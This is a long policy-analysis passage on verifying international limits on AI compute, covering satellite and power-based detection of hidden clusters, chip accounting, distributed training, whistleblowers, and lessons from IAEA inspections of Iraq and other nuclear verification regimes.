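A state that has bought, smuggled or made its chips still has to house, power and cool them. Whether outsiders notice depends mainly on how many chips there are. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project with 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and no government could keep that secret. But eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The hard cases are clusters of about 1,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

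### What gives a data centre away

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: watching declared clusters, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of them focus on declared clusters. They expect the search for undeclared clusters to fail first, because every sign of a data centre is weaker at a smaller site.

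Cooling equipment is the part of a computing cluster that satellites can see best. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and at that scale operators normally install cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Yet the facility needs only about 2,000 square metres. In an American government survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. Smaller clusters use more ordinary cooling equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show.

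| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings have them |

A second sign is steady electricity use. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Electricity use alone cannot identify an AI cluster, but it can help when combined with satellite images. A building that looks ordinary from above but draws 10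 megawatts all night is worth investigating. To get electricity records, monitors need help from utility companies, and a hostile state would be unlikely to allow that.

A search for smaller sites also has to cover many more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ordinary businesses that draw 0.1 megawatts around the clock are far more numerous.

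Some other detection methods are of limited use. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it stays on the cluster's internal network, where an outside eavesdropper cannot see it. Sensors can pick up the vibration and noise of cooling machinery, even underground. Someone has to place them near the site, though, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

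A large new data centre is visible long before it is finished. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images and regulatory filings to reconstruct the growth of one campus in Nebraska. Workers began clearing the land in November 2021, and Epoch AI judged that the first building was running by April 2024. Its analysts tracked the roofs, backup generators and cooling-tower fans as workers installed them. The third building took about 20 months from foundation to operation.

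It is harder to tell how much computing a site contains. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI estimates a building's cooling capacity from its fans and cooling units, and that the true figure can be half or twice the estimate. Analysts must then work out which chips are inside.

### The evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state does try to hide its chips, they think nobody can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

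The figure of 10,000 rests largely on one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that predicts from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. It detected every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show how well the method works on small data centres. A classifier that detects half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen.

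A monitor needs to know both what share of data centres a classifier recognises and how often it mistakes ordinary buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search through a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads, and somebody would have to check each one by other means.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published. They also say the effect of deliberate concealment has not been studied enough. Their argument about cooling gives the 10-megawatt figure some independent support, because it relies on engineering rather than Clymer's images, but the survey behind it covers American commercial buildings, and those in China or Russia may differ. Sites of 10 megawatts do seem much easier to find than sites of 1 megawatt, but any estimate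 of how many of either kind a real search would find is close to a guess.

How easily satellites can spot a site depends partly on how much power it uses, but a treaty would limit computing, and newer chips do more calculations with the same power. When the first Omaha building opened, it had about 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that the whole campus will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. At that rate, a site using 10 megawatts for its chips would contain about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents that monitors could enforce today might therefore be too low to enforce in a few years.

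### Counting the missing chips

Monitors could also add up all the chips that manufacturers have delivered and subtract those they can account for. The best public figures come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use them to give a world total of 20.2 million AI chips at the end of 2025, of which 15.7 million could be traced to a particular company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that these figures count H100-equivalents, not individual chips. It also estimates that only about 16 million were running by then, because buyers need time to install what they receive.

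Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the likely other owners, including smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

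A million is a shaky bound because it is the difference between two large estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the capacity of Google's own chips between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that range of 1.4 million for one company is already larger than the bound.

Sales records also identify a chip's buyer, who may no longer have it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, most likely about 660,000. Epoch AI's total for Chinese owners excludes these. Some may be recorded under a buyer in another country, and a monitor who counted only unaccounted-for chips would miss those.

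Epoch AI has also traced chips to particular buildings, and as of November 2025 the data centres it had identified contained about 15% of the world's AI computing. That share is a poor guide to what a determined search would find, because Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites and relied on public sources. It now covers 96 data centres, most of them in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of power for their chips. But it warns that it could miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together might contain a lot of computing. A 100-megawatt site is ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult.

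Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts about AI, describes a deal in which the United States and China monitor each other's chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

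The estimate comes from a model, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. It is still useful because it shows that a very good count can miss a large cluster. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic essay about the proposal, says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be 300,000 H100-equivalents today, and it grows with the world's stock. The essay also reports the group's calculation that a secret project of this relative size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

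### How long would a hidden cluster need?

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on what its owner can train with it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed size. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) set it at 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) would set it at 10²⁷ and require licences for runs of 10²⁵ or more.

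| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Proposals with their limit at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | None of the four |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

These training times assume 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed with 8-bit numbers as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer who could train entirely with 8-bit numbers would need about half as long.

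The strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is the hardest to enforce against a state that cheats, because the state could break it in a month with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with 10,000 hidden H100s would have to run them for eight years to break the rule. To do it within a year, the state would need nearly 80,000, and a site that large is difficult to hide.

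Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster may run. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Satellites begin to miss sites below about that size. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher. The thresholds for oversight are much lower. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters equivalent to 100 or more H100s, and Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters equivalent to more than 16. Rules at that level can work for owners who register, but monitors have little hope of finding such small clusters if their owners hide them.

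Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so a treaty meant to prevent that ability would have to lower its limit too and cover smaller clusters, even though such a limit is hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten also point to better hardware and to training methods that need less communication between chips. These let the same amount of compute fit into smaller or more scattered sites.

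The table also covers only training from scratch, but a state with 1,000 hidden H100s could instead run a stolen model or test new ideas. Scher cites a study that found about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a bigger cluster to test them.

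### Is a cluster as hard to find as a centrifuge plant?

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents should be easier to find than a small centrifuge plant. It needs about 10 megawatts, far more than Kemp's plant, which a diesel generator could run. The cluster's owner also has to get the chips from one of very few manufacturers.

Dust samples can expose a centrifuge plant only after someone has chosen a building to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the IAEA looks for undeclared facilities partly by investigating tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. A search for hidden clusters could work much the same way. Inspectors acting on a tip might easily recognise a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents that no satellite search would pick out, if they could get inside.

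Knowing where to look helped analysts greatly in Iran. In 2021, analysts at CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, were watching the construction of an underground centrifuge assembly hall near the known enrichment site at Natanz. Satellite images could not show the inside of the mountain, but Defense One (2021) reported that the analysts studied the surroundings, used software to track the construction workers, and judged that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion. Foreign analysts missed the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, which North Korea had fitted into an existing workshop, so there was little construction to see.

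The smallest useful centrifuge plant is well below the size that outsiders can reliably find. This is not yet true of AI clusters, if "useful" means able to match the best models. Colossus 2, the largest data centre by computing power on Epoch AI's list, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and draws 946 megawatts for its chips alone. A state that hid the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would have less than 1% of that computing power. But *Introducing Plan A* warns that once a dangerous AI needs no more than academic-grade hardware, no agreement between rivals could be cheat-proof, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Clusters would then be about as hard to find as centrifuges.

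### Training across several sites

A state could train a model across several small clusters instead of one large one. After each batch of data, the chips have to combine their updates to the model before continuing. Connections inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but those between distant sites are much slower. Researchers are therefore working on training methods that exchange less data. Scher suggests that a treaty might have to prohibit this research, because its success would make the treaty harder to verify.

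Decentralised training has so far worked only on a small scale. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it still used specialised AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate from Plan A that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is more than any state could use in secret.

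But 0.1% of the compute used to train a frontier model may be enough to break a strict rule. If a frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10²⁴, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A state could therefore already use distributed training to exceed the lowest proposed thresholds, even though it is a weak way to compete with the leading companies.

Dividing a cluster can make it easier to detect, because monitors have more chances to find a site. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding a single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner uses ten sites of 1,000 instead, and monitors have an independent 10% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In this example, dividing the cluster lowers the risk of detection only if the chance per site is below about 7%.

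These numbers are invented, but the chance could well be that low, because the signs of a data centre fade quickly below 10 megawatts. The chances of detecting each of the ten sites would not really be independent either. If analysts cannot recognise one 1-megawatt site in satellite images, they will probably miss all ten, and an engineer who defects from one site may know about the others.

### People who know

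The best argument that a state couldn't hide a large cluster is that too many people would know about it. Somebody has to buy the chips, connect the power, install the cooling and write the training code. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can all add confidence that no secret project exists. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if many of the best ones stopped publishing or changed jobs.

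Monitors could also pay informants. Scher points to the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme as a model. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that an offer of asylum might have to include the informant's family.

Commercial data centres show how hard it is to keep such a project secret in an open country. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how the data company found them even though developers often work through obscure holding companies, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Cleanview sells this kind of information and so has an interest in advertising its success, but Epoch AI also finds sites through permits and local records. In a closed state, neither organisation could count on such documents, and employees who talked would risk much worse than losing their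 jobs.

Nuclear programmes have a mixed record of keeping secrets. A few spies were enough to give away the design of the American bomb, but American analysts could not confirm a human source's report of Chinese centrifuges in the 1970s, and Libya's programme stayed secret for about sixteen years. A frontier AI project would probably have more leaks than a centrifuge programme, because centrifuge teams could be tiny and a frontier project would have hundreds of staff and a large construction site. A cluster of 1,000 H100s might not have more leaks, since a small site needs few people.

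AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China rely on auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new monitoring technology. These auditors might notice if a company's chips or senior engineers went missing, but they would be less likely to discover a military project that had never used that company's chips or staff.

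Fewer people may also need to know about a secret project. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect, and notes that copies of an AI system are much harder to detect than human researchers. A project that needed only a few trusted scientists would have fewer potential defectors. Electricians and suppliers would still know that the building existed, but most would have no reason to know what it was for.

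## What can inspectors verify, and what do inspections give away?

Inspectors who enter a building learn much more than a satellite can show, but they can enter only the places their agreement covers. In the 1980s the IAEA visited Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. Thome (1992), who worked on later IAEA inspections in Iraq, writes that the agency knew only what the earlier visits had shown. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at the same centre.

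### How Iraq hid enrichment beside inspected reactors

Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the hidden programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraqi officials told them that the programme was a response to Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor at Tuwaitha.

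Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium, including centrifuges, but relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The Manhattan Project had serious trouble running calutrons on a large scale. Most experts therefore thought no state would choose them, and some still found it hard to believe that Iraq had, even after inspectors began to uncover evidence.

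The experts had not considered how much modern electronics could improve a machine from the 1940s. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-controlled manufacturing. Export controls did not cover the materials and parts, which any research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered the large iron cores for its magnets from Europe as rough castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home.

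By 1991 Iraq was installing calutrons in a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which had its own 175-megawatt substation. During the Gulf War, foreign analysts could see a large industrial complex there but misjudged its purpose, identifying it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Analysts could also misjudge the purpose of a data centre. Davis and Kay calculate that the 70 planned calutrons would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight were running when American aircraft bombed the plant, and Davis and Kay could not tell whether Iraq would have got all 70 to work.

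The ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but the government kept hiding the programme. Its April 1991 declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and omitted Tarmiya, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Then a defector described a huge electromagnetic project. On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards refused to let them search it but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the desert. Other inspectors drove round and photographed the convoy, and Iraqis shot at them. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, according to the IAEA.

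Ten years of inspections had missed all this partly because Iraq's safeguards agreement dealt with declared nuclear material, and inspectors had no routine right to enter other buildings. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it grounds to start in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

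In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a general belief that NPT members would keep their promises. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, collects other explanations. In these accounts, the negotiators who designed safeguards around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, thought few states could build one, and believed no government would let inspectors roam its territory. Baker notes that the experts who offer these explanations usually cite little evidence.

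### What the Additional Protocol and dust samples changed

After Iraq, the IAEA began using powers it already had, then drafted the Additional Protocol, which states have been adopting since 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. It must also open every building on a nuclear site to inspectors at short notice (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *IAEA Additional Protocol*, 2021).

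Baute believes that Iraq could not have done most of its hidden work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had held these powers. He is probably right about Tuwaitha, but Tarmiya was a separate site that Iraq had never declared. The protocol lets inspectors take samples anywhere in a country, but a state may say it cannot give access to a particular place if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the question another way. Inspectors also need a reason to pick the place, and Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for this.

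Environmental sampling also dates from the inspections in Iraq. Inspectors could not collect ordinary samples from a bombed facility, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels, according to the IAEA. The agency's laboratories can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA says analysts can tell from a single particle how enriched the uranium is, whether it has been in a reactor and how old it is. The technique became part of normal inspections in 1996. It lets inspectors check a state's account of its past nuclear work even after the state has removed the equipment.

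Even under the stronger system, inspectors often can't confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still examining whether there was any undeclared material.

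### How good is the record?

Baker reviews three kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA inspections, treaties limiting Washington's and Moscow's missiles, and bans on nuclear testing. He finds that the strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal before acquiring them. No state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. An international sensor network, designed to have 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

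Earlier, weaker safeguards did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under comprehensive safeguards without the IAEA noticing. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. But inspectors working without the Additional Protocol had one notable success against concealment in 1992, when they found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration.

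Baker's finding of "zero known major failures" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few states have tested the strongest systems by attempting a serious violation. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. Inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three undeclared places there, and other governments had told them about some of those places. Even a system that misses half of all serious violations would catch three out of three one time in eight. Baker also acknowledges that the count would leave out any violation that remained secret. On the other hand, the strong systems may have had few violations to catch because they deterred states from trying.

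The record is clearest about declared sites, where inspectors know what to measure and can return. Inspections take place in two different relationships, which Panda and his co-author James McKeon think AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civil nuclear industry stays civil. Under an arms treaty, two rivals check each other and negotiate every detail of how they do it. Many plans for AI apply the IAEA's methods to a deal between the United States and China, in which two rivals would be checking each other.

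### Six ways to check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors of large-scale AI would first have to check that a declared training run was what its owner claimed, and then that no other large AI workload was running, either on the declared chips or in a hidden cluster. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. The table compares each layer with its nearest nuclear counterpart.

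| Layer | How it would work | Nearest nuclear method | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of what it has run | None | Some features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A device intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Monitors at the gates of missile factories | No |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much computing took place, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Material accounting, but nothing like the repetition | No |
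| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Defectors, as in Iraq | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Interviews with Iraqi scientists | Yes |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Tips to the IAEA | Yes |

The missile-factory method comes from a 1987 treaty and its successor, which let American and Soviet monitors check what left certain factories but not enter them. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* (2026) describes a draft scheme that would let adversaries check what happens inside each other's data centres. It cites decades of nuclear deals with Russia as evidence that rivals can reach such agreements without trusting each other.

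A log inside the chip has no good nuclear equivalent. Plutonium carries traces of its history, but physical processes leave these traces, and they are difficult to fake. Engineers have to design a chip's log, and the state under inspection may own the chip and have years to attack it. Rerunning a calculation to check it is also new, because nuclear inspectors can't rerun a reactor's past operation. The same code and data should give nearly the same result when run again.

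The lower the limit on computing, the more of a cluster's activity inspectors must account for. A declared cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. To show that its owner had not secretly exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would need to account for only about a fifth of that total. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to account for more than 99%. Low limits are therefore hard to check even when the owner has declared every chip.

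### Why track chips and not data centres?

Inspectors have to know where chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. One reason they give is that a state could probably hide clusters of about 5,000 chips and train a model across several of them.

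Scher and Thiergart also point out that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use when they wrote. A rule that opened every medium-sized data centre to inspection would cover many with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so monitors could start counting there. Scher and Thiergart would still watch data centres, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable. The count resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material and the use of unique identifiers for individual weapons under missile treaties.

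The low-tech version could start at once. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. In the high-tech version, a chip would answer signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A cheat could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Neither version would find chips that went missing before the count began.

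Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link just fast enough to send a trained model's answers to users. The group could then serve customers but could hardly take part in a large training run. The American offer of light-water reactors to North Korea followed a similar idea, since those reactors are better suited to generating power than to making weapons plutonium.

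### Could inspections begin now?

AI Frontiers argues that simple methods are enough. A secret training run would be very hard to hide from inspectors who worked alongside a company's staff, examined its hardware and questioned its employees. This is plausible for a declared site whose owner cooperates, but it assumes the kind of access that rival governments have usually been most reluctant to grant.

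David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let owners switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

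An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors need little equipment to check that a data centre is switched off, but much more to check that it is being used to answer customers' questions and not to train a new model. The second task matters more for a lasting agreement, because few governments would keep their data centres idle for years.

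### Three inspections or seven

Inspections that show a state is complying with an arms control deal may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is why arms control is so rare. As *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarises their theory, a deal is possible only if the least access that would reassure one side is no more than the other can safely allow.

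In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than technical calculations. Inspections were also opportunities for spying.

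The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so compromising on five might not have saved the talks. Later that year they signed a narrower treaty that banned the tests they could detect from outside but left underground tests legal, since checking for those required visits.

Governments can come to accept inspections they once refused. According to Baker, the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the talks that led to the first missile limits in 1972, because it feared espionage. Yet the 1987 treaty allowed on-site inspections, and later treaties extended them to long-range missiles. Negotiators found ways to hide what inspectors did not need to see. Under the 2010 New START treaty, for example, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers concealed their design. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had also improved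 by 1987, so better techniques were not the only reason for the change.

Compute looks harder to inspect than missiles but easier than biotechnology. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between a missile silo and a fermenter. A silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. A large AI cluster is visible, like a silo, but the same chips may do commercial, scientific and military work. An inspector who examined its equipment and records could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and how a company trains its best models.

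Monitors can also give away their own secrets. In 1995, the American ambassador showed India a satellite photograph of Pokhran, and in doing so revealed what the satellites could see.

### Does better analysis make agreement easier?

Daley accepts that better AI analysis of satellite images and sensor data would let inspectors learn more from less access, but argues that AI may still make agreement harder. The same analysis can extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a state handed them over. A series of short reports on chip use might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with power data, job advertisements and publications. A rival can also store the reports and re-examine them later with more capable AI.

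Daley expects a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences will hand over less data, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying and will ask for more access, which will make the first government more afraid. Domestic opponents of an agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a standard of proof that no inspection could meet. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering, and opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

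Daley proposes a mechanism but has no measurements of it, because no government yet monitors another's AI under a treaty. Better analysis could also make inspections less revealing, since a rival will learn more from satellites, hiring records and trade data with or without an agreement. If it can already work out how a laboratory operates, inspections give away less that is new. But a small piece of inside information may also be what the rival needs to interpret the public data. Daley's argument is most convincing for stored records, because a government has to decide what to release before it knows what future analysts will be able to learn from it.

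### Can a check reveal compliance and nothing else?

Supporters of technical verification reply that inspectors do not need to see the secrets. A developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of its code, data and model at regular intervals during training. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that would expose any later change to a file without disclosing its contents. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat the training for those intervals. Inspectors would learn only whether the results matched and whether the run obeyed the rules.

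Choosing intervals at random makes this efficient. If 1% of the intervals were false, checking 300 at random would give a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The IAEA accepts a similar chance of detection, 90 to 95%, when it samples containers of the most sensitive nuclear material. But the calculation assumes that the computer detects every false interval it checks, and Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such tests among the unsolved research problems.

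Both sides would also have to trust the computer. China would have reason to suspect hidden weaknesses in a machine built from American chips, and the United States would be equally wary of Chinese chips. Daley notes that recent work has measured and reduced leaks, but only in six narrow verification tasks, not in a whole system under attack by a state. He wants designers to test how much each check reveals when inspectors repeat it many times, and to let the inspected side see what the inspectors kept.

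Privacy-preserving checks seem to be the best available way to verify declared chips. They help much less with hidden clusters, because the operators of a secret site won't submit fingerprints. To follow up a suspicion, inspectors would have to visit a particular building, as they did at Fallujah, and that building might be a military site with secrets unrelated to AI. Chip counts could make such visits rarer, but an agreement would still need rules for them, and the number allowed each year could be as contentious as it was in 1963.

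### Where governments stand

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN's scientific advisers had already looked at how such oversight might work. Their *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) described compute as a practical place to check, for much the same reasons as Sastry and colleagues.

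No inspection system has followed. Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it. An inspector would most need to see those two countries' chips and data centres.

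Some Americans, including the defence policy institute NIPP, think arms control is the wrong approach to AI. NIPP argues that it was designed to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the industry behind it. This is a strong objection to limiting AI as a whole, but a weaker one to a rule on very large training runs, which need chips and power that inspectors can count. Even so, a government that sees AI mainly as industrial competition has little reason to admit a competitor's inspectors.

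Governments could test verification methods together before they agree on any limit. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. These methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which might begin unofficially. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start while a deal still looks unlikely, although they expect politics to remain the main obstacle. Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers can grow, as the IAEA's did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors.

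## How much time do controls buy, and what can be done with it?

A control that eventually fails can still gain time. Some of that time is delay, the extra time a state needs because it could not simply buy what it wanted. The rest is warning, the time between someone noticing a violation and the violator succeeding. A control can provide a lot of one and little of the other. American satellites gave warning of Narasimha Rao's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995, but by then India faced no physical obstacle to testing. Poor uranium ore slowed the Soviet bomb project, but the 1949 test still came without warning.

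### Slowed or waiting?

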